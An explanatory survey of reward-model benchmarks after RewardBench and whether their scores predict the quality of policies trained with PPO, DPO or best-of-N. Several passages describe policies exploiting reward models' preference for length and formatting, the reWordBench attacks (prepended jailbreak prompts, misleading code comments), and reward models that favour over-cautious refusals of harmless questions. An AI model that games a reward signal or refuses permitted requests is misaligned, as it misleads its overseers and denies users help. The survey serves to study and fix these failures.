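# Reward-model benchmarks after RewardBench and how well they predict the trained policy

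## Reward models, RewardBench and the aim of its successors

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers can use this score to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, which is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also leave the language model unchanged, sample several responses from it and keep the one with the highest score. In both cases, the language model is called the policy. Its downstream quality is how good its answers are after this training or selection, as measured by benchmarks or human voters.

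A poor reward model produces a poor policy, but the only sure way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and evaluate the result. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this prohibitively expensive in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Reward-model benchmarks avoid the training run by using prompts with responses of known quality and checking whether the reward model scores the better responses higher. The results are used to predict how useful the reward model will be in training, which works only if reward models with higher benchmark scores also yield better policies. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, appeared in March 2024 with no evidence that they do. Four later benchmarks, RM-Bench, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), RMB and RewardBench 2, were each published with some test of this relationship.

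### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models are trained on preference data. Each example contains a prompt, two responses, and a judgement by a person or a language model of which response is better. The better response is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers usually build a reward model by copying an existing language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number.

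To connect those numbers with the judgements, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, use the standard choice, the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}.$$

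Training adjusts the network so that the recorded judgements become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{R(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - R(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The model then gives the recorded judgement a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training raises the chosen response's score to 4, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. If the original scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and the next update would push strongly towards swapping them. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of 2 can't be interpreted without the other response's score.

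### Best-of-N, PPO and DPO

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of the scores. The policy produces $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the top one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} R(x, y_i).$$

The policy's weights stay the same, so the result cannot be better than the best of the $N$ responses. The reward model only has to rank a good one first.

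Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it leans on the reward model much harder. The policy generates responses to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Then the policy, now slightly different, generates again. The reward model therefore has to score on-policy responses, fresh ones from the very model in training, and these can drift away from anything in its own training data. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write the goal as

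$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy before PPO, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from degenerating as training increases its reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the loop. It starts from the fact that the PPO objective has an exact solution, and that one can rearrange this solution to express the reward through the policy:

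$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The difference goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, which trains the policy directly on fixed pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so standard DPO needs no separate reward model. Developers can still use a reward model's scores to decide which of the policy's sampled responses become the chosen and rejected ones, as in PPE's downstream test. The same algebra lets any DPO-trained model serve as a reward model, using the ratio of its probabilities to those of the reference model. RewardBench tested many such models.

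### Accuracy and correlation

Most reward-model benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, compute it by simple counting. With $n$ test pairs, and with $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ for the chosen and rejected responses to prompt $x_i$, it is

$$\frac{\text{number of pairs with } R(x_i, y_i^{+}) > R(x_i, y_i^{-})}{n}.$$

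Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so 2 against 1 and 4 against 1 in the example above each count as one correct pair.

Whether accuracy forecasts anything is a question about many reward models at once, and the usual summary is the Pearson correlation. Let $a_i$ be the benchmark score of reward model $i$ and $b_i$ the downstream quality of the policy that it helped to produce, with $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ the averages. Then

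$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}.$$

An $r$ of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, -1 that they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 that there is no straight-line relation. Its size does not depend on how steep the line is, so $r$ can be 0.9 even when the best and worst policies differ by a single point. It is also very noisy when there are few reward models. At the conventional 5% level, $r$ has to exceed about 0.95 to be significant with four reward models, 0.67 with nine, 0.48 with 17 and 0.18 with 113, which are the numbers of reward models in the successors' main downstream tests.

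### What RewardBench contains

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities developed RewardBench. Its core set has 2,985 prompts in four categories. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response.

The Chat category has 358 pairs, drawn from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two existing tests of chat models. Each of the 290 AlpacaEval pairs compares answers from two models: GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, Llama 2 Chat 70B against Guanaco 13B, or Tülu 2 70B against an older OpenAI model, davinci-003. The MT-Bench pairs are based on earlier ratings, for instance an answer rated 10 against one rated 1.

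Chat Hard has 456 pairs. A few are MT-Bench answers with close ratings. The rest come from LLMBar, a collection whose adversarial part is designed to fool language models acting as judges. A typical rejected response in that part is fluent and well formatted but answers a slightly different question.

RewardBench's Safety category has 740 pairs. In most of them the correct response refuses a harmful request, but in 250 the prompt is a harmless question that contains an alarming word, and the correct response answers it.

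Reasoning is the largest category, with 1,431 pairs. Of these, 984 contain working code and a buggy version of it, across six programming languages. The other 447 contain a human-written solution to a maths problem and a language model's wrong solution.

RewardBench's headline score is a weighted average of accuracy on five sections. Four are the main categories, which count equally, and the fifth is Prior Sets, which holds some 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets and counts at half weight. Within the Reasoning category, maths and code have equal weight. In the results Lambert and colleagues published, the top model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard. Several weaker models also exceeded 96 on Chat, so scores in that category barely distinguished them from the top model.

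### Three complaints

Liu and colleagues object that benchmark builders, to save money, often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then pick the better response by recognising the style of strong models, without checking the content. That cue is useless in PPO, where every response comes from the same policy. The objection applies fully to the AlpacaEval pairs and partly to the maths pairs, where a human wrote one response and a machine the other. It barely applies to the code pairs, where the two versions often differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

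*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) separately criticizes RewardBench's prompts. Some come from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and HumanEval (the original source of the code problems), which developers also use to test finished policies. If the same prompts appear in both the reward-model benchmark and the downstream test, a correlation between the two may partly reflect the overlap. Prompts that have been public for years can also leak into training data, and there were signs that developers had tuned reward models to RewardBench itself.

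Lambert and colleagues themselves raised the most serious criticism of RewardBench, which is that the link between its scores and usefulness in RLHF had yet to be established. In their conclusion, they describe studying this link as a crucial next step, with experiments on best-of-N and PPO still under way. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt that the link would be strong. A reward model's job is to reward high-quality responses, and comparing two given responses does not test that directly. Frick and colleagues later reported that, among top models, RewardBench scores were negatively related to downstream performance.

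### An early warning from PPO

Ivison and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on RewardBench, published the first substantial evidence in June 2024. They trained four reward models from the Tülu 2 family, at two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters) and on two datasets, the synthetic preference collection UltraFeedback and a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other sources. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the same policy, Tülu 2 13B, and to train that policy with PPO on the UltraFeedback prompts.

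| Reward model | RewardBench | Average with best-of-16 | GSM8K (school maths) after PPO | Average of all benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

(The best-of-16 average covers only the benchmarks that call for long answers, so it is not comparable with the last column.)

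Before PPO the policy averaged 56.8, and training with any of the four reward models raised that by roughly five or six points. The choice of reward model made little difference to the final averages, which ranged over 1.2 points, while the RewardBench scores ranged over almost 19. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the lowest final average. The Pearson correlation between RewardBench score and final average is about -0.35, which with only four data points is not evidence of a negative relation but does not support a positive one either.

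The result has two possible explanations. RewardBench may have measured the wrong thing, in which case a better benchmark could predict PPO results more accurately. Or PPO may be insensitive to differences of this size between reward models, which would leave little for any benchmark to predict. The best-of-16 results at least partly support the first explanation, because the two 70B models were clearly ahead of the 13B ones, while RewardBench ranked the 13B mixture model first. But the PPO averages did not follow the best-of-16 ranking either. PPO with the 70B mixture model, which was second-best at picking responses, had a lower average than PPO with the smallest and least accurate of the four reward models.

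The reward model can still matter despite the flat average, which combines maths with skills such as factual knowledge that preference training barely changed in these experiments. On GSM8K alone, the four policies were seven points apart. When Ivison and colleagues switched the PPO prompts to the GSM8K training set, both 70B reward models brought large gains, and the best policy's score rose from 46% to 62%. A stronger reward model seems to help when the training prompts involve what it does better, which is hard to tell from any single benchmark score. With only one policy and four reward models, though, these results support little more than a warning against relying on such a score.

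### The four successors

Later benchmarks changed different things. RM-Bench and RMB have similar names and appeared in the same month, but they have little in common. RM-Bench (Liu et al.) focuses on small errors and control of style, while RMB (Zhou et al.) focuses on breadth, with 49 kinds of request. Much of PPE (Frick et al.) comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote. RMB and RewardBench 2 both rely on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

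| Benchmark | Authors and date | Size | Source of prompts | Source of labels | Item format | Downstream test in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues, October 2024 | 1,327 prompts | Existing test sets, including AlpacaEval, HumanEvalPack, MATH and XSTest | Human checks, unit tests, known maths answers | One right and one wrong response, each in three styles | PPO policies from four reward models |
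| PPE | Frick and colleagues, October 2024 | 16,038 pairs, plus 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Chatbot Arena users; five existing benchmarks | Users' votes; automatic checks of correctness | Pairs; sets of 32 responses | DPO with nine reward models, then votes on Chatbot Arena |
| RMB | Zhou and colleagues, October 2024 | Over 18,000 pairs from about 3,200 prompts | Mainly WildChat | Scores from GPT-4 | Pairs; lists with one winner and several losers | Best-of-5 selection on three outside benchmarks |
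| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues, 2025 | 1,865 prompts | About 70% unreleased WildChat prompts; the rest from a safety dataset or written for the benchmark | Varies by domain: language-model judges, checking programs, majority votes, manual checks | One right and three wrong responses; several right ones in one domain | Best-of-16 with 113 reward models; PPO with 17 |

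## Response pairs that differ by a subtle error, and the control for style

In RewardBench, the right answer often came from a stronger model than the wrong one, so a reward model could pick it out by its more polished writing. RM-Bench removes most of this cue by using one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write both answers in most pairs. It also includes each answer in three styles, so style can favour the right answer, the wrong one or neither.

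### Building the pairs

For the chat domain, Liu and colleagues started from AlpacaEval and removed the prompts that don't depend on factual knowledge, which left 519. GPT-4o answered each one. They then gave GPT-4o a long instruction with 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a text by inserting a single factual error. In one of the examples, the two cruciate ligaments of the knee become three. Human annotators checked that the first answer was correct and that the second really contained an error, and they dropped the prompt if either check failed. Only 129 prompts survived, about a quarter. (The paper's text gives 183, but 129 is the figure in its table of statistics and the one that fits the benchmark's total of 1,327.)

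The errors in the code and maths pairs are GPT-4o's own mistakes rather than inserted ones. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each problem several times, at a setting that makes its answers vary, and used unit tests or known solutions to separate right answers from wrong ones. They kept one of each and dropped any problem that GPT-4o always solved or never solved. This left 228 code problems and 529 maths problems, presumably of middling difficulty for GPT-4o. The errors can be plausible. For example, one task is to write a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, with the false explanation that it rounds halves this way.

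The safety domain has 441 prompts. Of these, 157 only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these, GPT-4o wrote both the right answer, which is helpful, and the wrong one, a refusal written under instructions that made it over-cautious. The other 284 prompts are harmful, and the right answer is GPT-4o's refusal. The wrong answer contains harmful information and comes from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety restrictions. So in about a fifth of RM-Bench, authorship is still a cue to the right answer, and the difference between a refusal and a harmful answer is not subtle.

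### One wrong word against a longer answer

The paper illustrates the problem with three short answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, scored by a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The first correctly says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and it scores 4.48. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, but is otherwise identical and scores 4.47. The third keeps the error, adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scores 4.66.

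The false word lowered the score by 0.01 points, while the uninformative extra clause raised it by 0.19. Pairwise accuracy still counts the comparison between the correct answer and the short wrong one as a success. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give a 50.2% chance that a judge would prefer the correct answer to the short wrong one, and a 45.5% chance that they would prefer it to the long wrong one. A policy trained with PPO on these scores would gain 19 times as much reward from padding as from getting the fact right.

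### Three styles and nine comparisons

GPT-4o tends to write long answers in Markdown, so Liu and colleagues used the original answers as the most elaborate of their three styles. They had GPT-4o remove the formatting without changing the content, which gave a detailed version in plain text, and then summarise that version into a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three right and three wrong answers, and comparing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine results.

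The share of correct results for each combination of styles goes into a 3×3 matrix. The percentages here are invented but resemble those of a typical reward model from 2024.

| Right answer's style | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| Detailed | 88 | 72 | 48 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 95 | 84 | 74 |

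Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer is also the more elaborate one:

$$\frac{88 + 95 + 84}{3} = 89.$$

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where the styles match:

$$\frac{70 + 72 + 74}{3} = 72.$$

Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the richer style:

$$\frac{45 + 30 + 48}{3} = 41.$$

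The overall average is 67.3. A reward model that always scored the more elaborate answer higher, whatever its content, would have 100% easy accuracy and 0% hard accuracy. If style had no effect on the scores, easy, normal and hard accuracy would be roughly the same. The gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how strongly style affects the scores, while normal accuracy better indicates whether the reward model can find errors at all. The official scoring calculates these figures within each domain and gives the four domains equal weight, so the 129 chat prompts count as much as the 529 maths prompts.

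The control for style is loose because answers with the same style label can differ in length. In chat, a concise right answer averages 40 tokens and a Markdown one 423. In code, the averages are 503 and 664, so a hard pair in code tests a reward model's bias towards length much less than a hard pair in chat. Within chat, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and detailed right ones 351, which makes even some "normal" pairs slightly hard for a reward model that favours length.

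### The results of 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy, with 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. The last figure became the paper's headline result because it is worse than random guessing, but it is not the highest hard accuracy. Seven of the 20 highest-ranked models exceeded 50% on hard pairs, including Nemotron-340B-Reward at 56.1%. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leader in RewardBench's published results, later scored 69.2 on RM-Bench.

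The best reward model at the time scored 95.7% on safety, but averaged 60.6% in maths and 54.5% in code. On hard pairs, where the wrong solution looked more thorough than the right one, its accuracy fell to 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, meaning it scored the wrong solution higher about seven times in ten.

Scoring correctness and verbosity separately, as Nemotron-340B-Reward does, only partly solves this. On RM-Bench, its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain, and the two groups overlapped heavily in code and maths. DPO models scored two to five points higher than classifiers trained on the same four preference datasets, provided that the reference model was available for computing the reward.

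The bias toward longer responses probably begins in the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. This imbalance is mild, but reward models turn it into a strong link between length and score, which policies trained with them readily exploit.

### The best scores since then

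In July 2025, Skywork AI published a series of reward models whose results far exceeded those of 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest model scored 96.0% on RM-Bench and 93.5% on its hard pairs.

| Reward model | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Classifier | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
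| GPT-4o | General model used as a judge | – | – | – | 73.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Generative | – | – | – | 82.7 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | Generative, with reasoning | – | – | – | 83.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
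| The same, with 40M data | Classifier | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

Generative reward models write text before they judge, and the ones in *RM-R1* reason explicitly first. They reached 79% to 84%, clearly ahead of the older classifiers. But newer plain Bradley-Terry classifiers with only eight billion parameters scored highest. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues still described the Skywork series as the state of the art in robustness to length and formatting.

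Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute the gain to data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People checked a small part using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Reward models trained on those labels helped filter the rest, leaving about 26 million pairs. The strongest model was also trained on some of the discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped.

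A comparison with ordinary data supports their explanation. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained reward models from the same Qwen3-8B language model on about 40,000 human-labelled pairs. These models averaged between 67% and 71%, with hard accuracy between 35% and 44%, whereas the Skywork classifier built on Qwen3-8B had 70.1% hard accuracy. Miao and colleagues also trained fewer of the weights, so data may not explain the whole difference. Data also doesn't explain why the Llama 3.1 8B classifier beat the Qwen3-8B one by ten points on average and 16 on hard pairs, since both were trained on the same 26 million pairs. Style bias is therefore no longer inevitable, but a developer who trains on a standard dataset can still expect it.

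These comparisons call for some caution because the Skywork team measured its own models, and its figures for older models do not always match those in the original paper. For example, the two sources give 50.7% and 62.8% for InternLM2-20B-Reward's hard accuracy.

### Better hard accuracy without better judgement

A reward model's hard accuracy can rise simply because it favours short answers. Of the top 20 models tested in 2024, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard accuracy, at 69.4%, but its easy accuracy was only 57.5%.

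Wang and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately. They trained a reward model on about 74,500 preference pairs, estimated how extra weight on each pair would change the model's performance on easy, normal and hard comparisons, and retrained it with weights chosen to gain accuracy on hard comparisons by giving up accuracy on easy ones. As a check, they trained another version whose weights depended only on how much longer the chosen response was than the rejected one.

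| Training of the Gemma 2 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Pairs reweighted by estimated effect | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Pairs reweighted by length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 |

(The first two rows are averages of five runs and the third is a single run.)

The first reweighting raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by 14.0. Normal accuracy fell slightly, so the reward model had become less biased but no better at finding errors. The length-only version overcorrected, producing the opposite bias. It has the highest hard accuracy of the three but is the worst reward model, since its RewardBench 2 score also fell by 9.4 points.

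As a side effect, the main intervention lowered easy accuracy on harmless questions that sound alarming from 96.3% to 52.2%, because the reward model now often scored a short refusal above a full answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was a much longer answer. Their method had given these pairs low or negative weights, as if they taught only a preference for length. Restoring the pairs' normal weight raised easy accuracy to 83.0% with no loss of hard accuracy. Length is sometimes a legitimate sign of quality, so a correction that treats it purely as bias can train the reward model to prefer worse responses.

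The overall average can also mislead by rising while hard accuracy falls. When Miao and colleagues replaced the standard scoring layer on a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, with their own design, the average rose from 58.0% to 59.8%. Easy accuracy rose by 13 points, but hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. Anyone who uses RM-Bench to choose a reward model needs all three figures.

Developers have also begun to use RM-Bench to build their methods. Wang and colleagues computed their weights from its pairs, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 350 of its prompts to develop a method and the rest to test it. Scores obtained this way are weaker evidence of how a reward model would perform on unfamiliar material.

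### Rewording the input

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of changes that a reward model should ignore. It transforms RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, then measures how far accuracy drops.

Some of the transformations are mechanical. They put ten quotation marks on each side of the text, add spaces around punctuation, or append a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true" several times. Others imitate noise a reward model could encounter in use, including typos, paraphrases, and text translated into Spanish and back or converted to speech and back. A final group targets particular subjects. For code, one transformation adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one. The safety transformations prepend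 known jailbreak prompts.

Wu and colleagues tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench, seven classifiers and three generative models, and accuracy fell for all of them, in many cases to below 50%. In RewardBench's maths pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so a good part of the original scores had come from recognising the box. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) warns of the same artefact and adds that it favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

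The transformations also changed the ranking, and the classifier with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28. This is worse than a uniform drop for a benchmark meant to help developers choose between reward models. Still, the size of the drops requires some care to interpret. A comment that calls correct code bad is an attack that a policy is unlikely to produce by accident. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the authors checked only a small sample of them for changes in meaning.

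Their remedy is to train a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. With $s$ for the human rating of response $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ for the paraphrase, training minimises the average of

$$\left(R(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2.$$

The first term moves the score towards the human rating. The second penalises any difference between the two versions, and $\alpha$, set to 10 in the main experiments, controls the strength of this penalty.

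| RewardBench category | Standard training: original → transformed | With the paraphrase penalty: original → transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty reduced the drop in every category and roughly halved it in the two chat categories. It also helped with transformations very unlike paraphrasing. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples helped too, but less. However, the penalty lowered scores on the original pairs by two to six points, and in safety the standard model scored higher even after transformation.

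The more robust reward model scores lower in all four RewardBench categories. Wu and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses, and also fine-tuned a policy on responses picked this way. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the robust version's outputs in every setting, in up to 59% of comparisons. So in this small but direct test, RewardBench accuracy ranked the two reward models in the wrong order. Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases used in training, which may have biased the result somewhat. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has since used reWordBench to test a different approach to robust training.

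### Are these a policy's real mistakes?

One objection to RM-Bench is that its errors were made on instruction, unlike those of a policy in training. In the chat pairs, GPT-4o was told to change a detail in a correct answer. A policy that gets a fact wrong usually does so because it lacks the knowledge, and the surrounding text may then fit the mistake much better than it does in an edited answer. A reward model could learn to spot a false detail in an otherwise expert text and still miss an answer that is consistently wrong. The refusals of harmless questions are also artificial, because GPT-4o was instructed to open them with a stock apology.

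The objection is much weaker for code and maths, where the errors are GPT-4o's own failed attempts. These two domains account for 757 of the 1,327 prompts. However, the errors all come from one 2024 model, and a weaker or newer policy may not make the same ones.

The style rewrites divide a continuous range of lengths and formats into three steps, and GPT-4o may change more than style when it summarises. In the paper's appendix, the detailed right answer about Schrödinger's cat gives the physicist's nationality and the year of the thought experiment, but the wrong answer matched to it in style leaves out both. A reward model could choose correctly there because it favours detail.

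Liu and colleagues point out that none of the reward models they tested was built on GPT-4o, so none had inherited a preference for its style, and they plan to add responses from other models. This addresses favouritism but not whether the errors are typical. They also found that one reward model strongly favoured bare code over code with an explanation, a bias that RM-Bench does not cover. To check the benchmark's realism, they compared its scores with best-of-N results and with policies trained by PPO, but only for a few reward models, all used with Tülu 2 policies.

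## Where the prompts, responses and correct answers come from

RM-Bench controls how two responses differ. PPE, RMB and RewardBench 2 focus more on where the prompts, responses and correct answers come from, and they take different approaches. Prompts can come from public tests or from real users. Wrong answers can be genuine mistakes or planted ones. The judgment of which answer is correct can come from a program, a voter or a language model.

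### Reused prompts and new ones

PPE's correctness set takes its prompts from five public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (competition maths), GPQA (hard science questions), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instruction following that a program can check). Answers to all five can be marked automatically. But developers also use these benchmarks to test finished policies, and Malik and colleagues object to this overlap, as they do with RewardBench.

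The overlap can inflate a correlation. Suppose two reward models are equally good at unfamiliar maths, each picking the right response in 70% of pairs, but the second model's training data includes the MATH test problems, so it reaches 90% on those. A benchmark built from MATH then scores the models 70 and 90, and a best-of-N test on MATH also puts the second model ahead because it was trained on the same problems. The benchmark seems to have predicted downstream quality perfectly, even though the two models would perform equally well on new maths problems. A milder form of this inflation can occur without leaked test problems. If both tests expect answers in the same format, a reward model that happens to give higher scores to that format will do better on both.

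Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility". They propose refreshing the data with new votes, which they can collect at any time, and with any other benchmark that has an automatic checker. This only helps as long as someone keeps doing it, and scores from different editions wouldn't be directly comparable.

PPE's human-preference set comes from Chatbot Arena conversations rather than public tests. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 conversations so that 20 popular models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful content, then took 16,038 of the remaining comparisons. Of these, 8,842 are in English, and the rest cover well over a hundred languages. The prompts are realistic, but they are not independent of PPE's downstream test. Chatbot Arena users also judged the trained policies, and 7,000 of the 8,000 prompts used for DPO training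 came from the same 50,000 conversations. This overlap gives the human-preference set an advantage in predicting those users' votes.

RMB's WildChat prompts come from the public release, which anyone could have trained on, while most of RewardBench 2's prompts are WildChat queries that had never been released. Malik and colleagues filtered these for quality and topic, and cut an initial set of about 3,000 to 1,865 by hand. They also used software from the Tülu 3 project, an open recipe for training chat models, to make sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations.

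This is the most careful sourcing of the four benchmarks, although its protection fades once the data is public. The check also covers only prompts, not kinds of task. Each prompt in the Precise IF (instruction following) domain carries an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". These constraints come from the taxonomy of IFBench, a newer test of policies, so the domain is not independent evidence for a developer who evaluates policies on IFBench.

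### Signs of tuning to the first RewardBench

Malik and colleagues compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench, both for reward models they had trained themselves and for outside models. The scores agreed less closely for the outside models, a sign that developers had tuned them to the original version. Choosing data and settings to do well on that version would raise a model's score there above what its general ability warrants.

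The evidence is indirect because it doesn't identify any RewardBench prompt in any training set, and Malik and colleagues claim only a potential problem. The results could also arise without such overlap. The team's own models share a training method and two data sources, so they should behave consistently, while outside models differ in both method and data.

Correlations also depend heavily on how widely the scores spread. The two RewardBench versions correlate at 0.97 across the 17 reward models used for PPO, but three of those models were deliberately trained on flipped labels and score far below the others on both versions. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90. A pool of outside models with no such failures could show a weaker correlation even if nobody had tuned anything.

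### RMB's 49 scenarios

Zhou and colleagues sorted RMB's prompts into scenarios, on the idea that people want different things in different situations. For example, a summary should be brief, but a story need not be. A model should firmly refuse to help with a violent crime, while its reply to a message about self-harm should also be compassionate. The 37 helpfulness scenarios are grouped under 12 tasks, such as coding, translation, role-play and brainstorming. Another 12 scenarios test harmlessness and cover topics including privacy, hate speech and weapons.

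GPT-4, another language model and a person all took part in classifying the helpfulness prompts. Zhou and colleagues then removed easy prompts, meaning those that a weak 7B model already answered well or, on the harmlessness side, safely. (The paper's text gives 3,197 prompts and more than 18,000 pairs, but its tables add up to 3,155 and 17,131.)

The fine division is useful mainly for harmlessness, where a single safety score would hide how much results vary by scenario. The best reward models performed fairly evenly across the helpfulness tasks, but in sex-related scenarios some exceeded 70% accuracy while others fell below chance. All of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

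A second finding, that helpfulness and harmlessness trade off, is less convincing. Zhou and colleagues infer it from a rank correlation of -0.57 between the two among the ten best models. But picking the ten models with the best overall average tends to create a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one goal only gets in if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models on their leaderboard, models that are good at one goal are usually good at the other, with a Pearson correlation of about 0.70 between pairwise accuracy on the two.

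### Responses from the policy itself

In PPO all the responses come from one policy, and PPE's correctness set comes closest to reproducing that. For each source benchmark, Frick and colleagues took 500 random prompts, or all of them if there were fewer, and had one model answer each prompt 32 times. They marked every answer with the benchmark's own checker. They dropped prompts where all 32 answers were right or all were wrong, because choosing among the answers could make no difference. They also dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right, except where a benchmark left few options, so the remaining prompts normally have between 4 and 28 correct answers.

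They repeated this for four models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) and kept up to 128 prompts per model from each benchmark. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs of answers for each prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model.

On MBPP-Plus, some models wrote almost the same program every time. To get 32 different answers, Frick and colleagues asked for comments explaining each part of the code, which made the answers longer and more varied.

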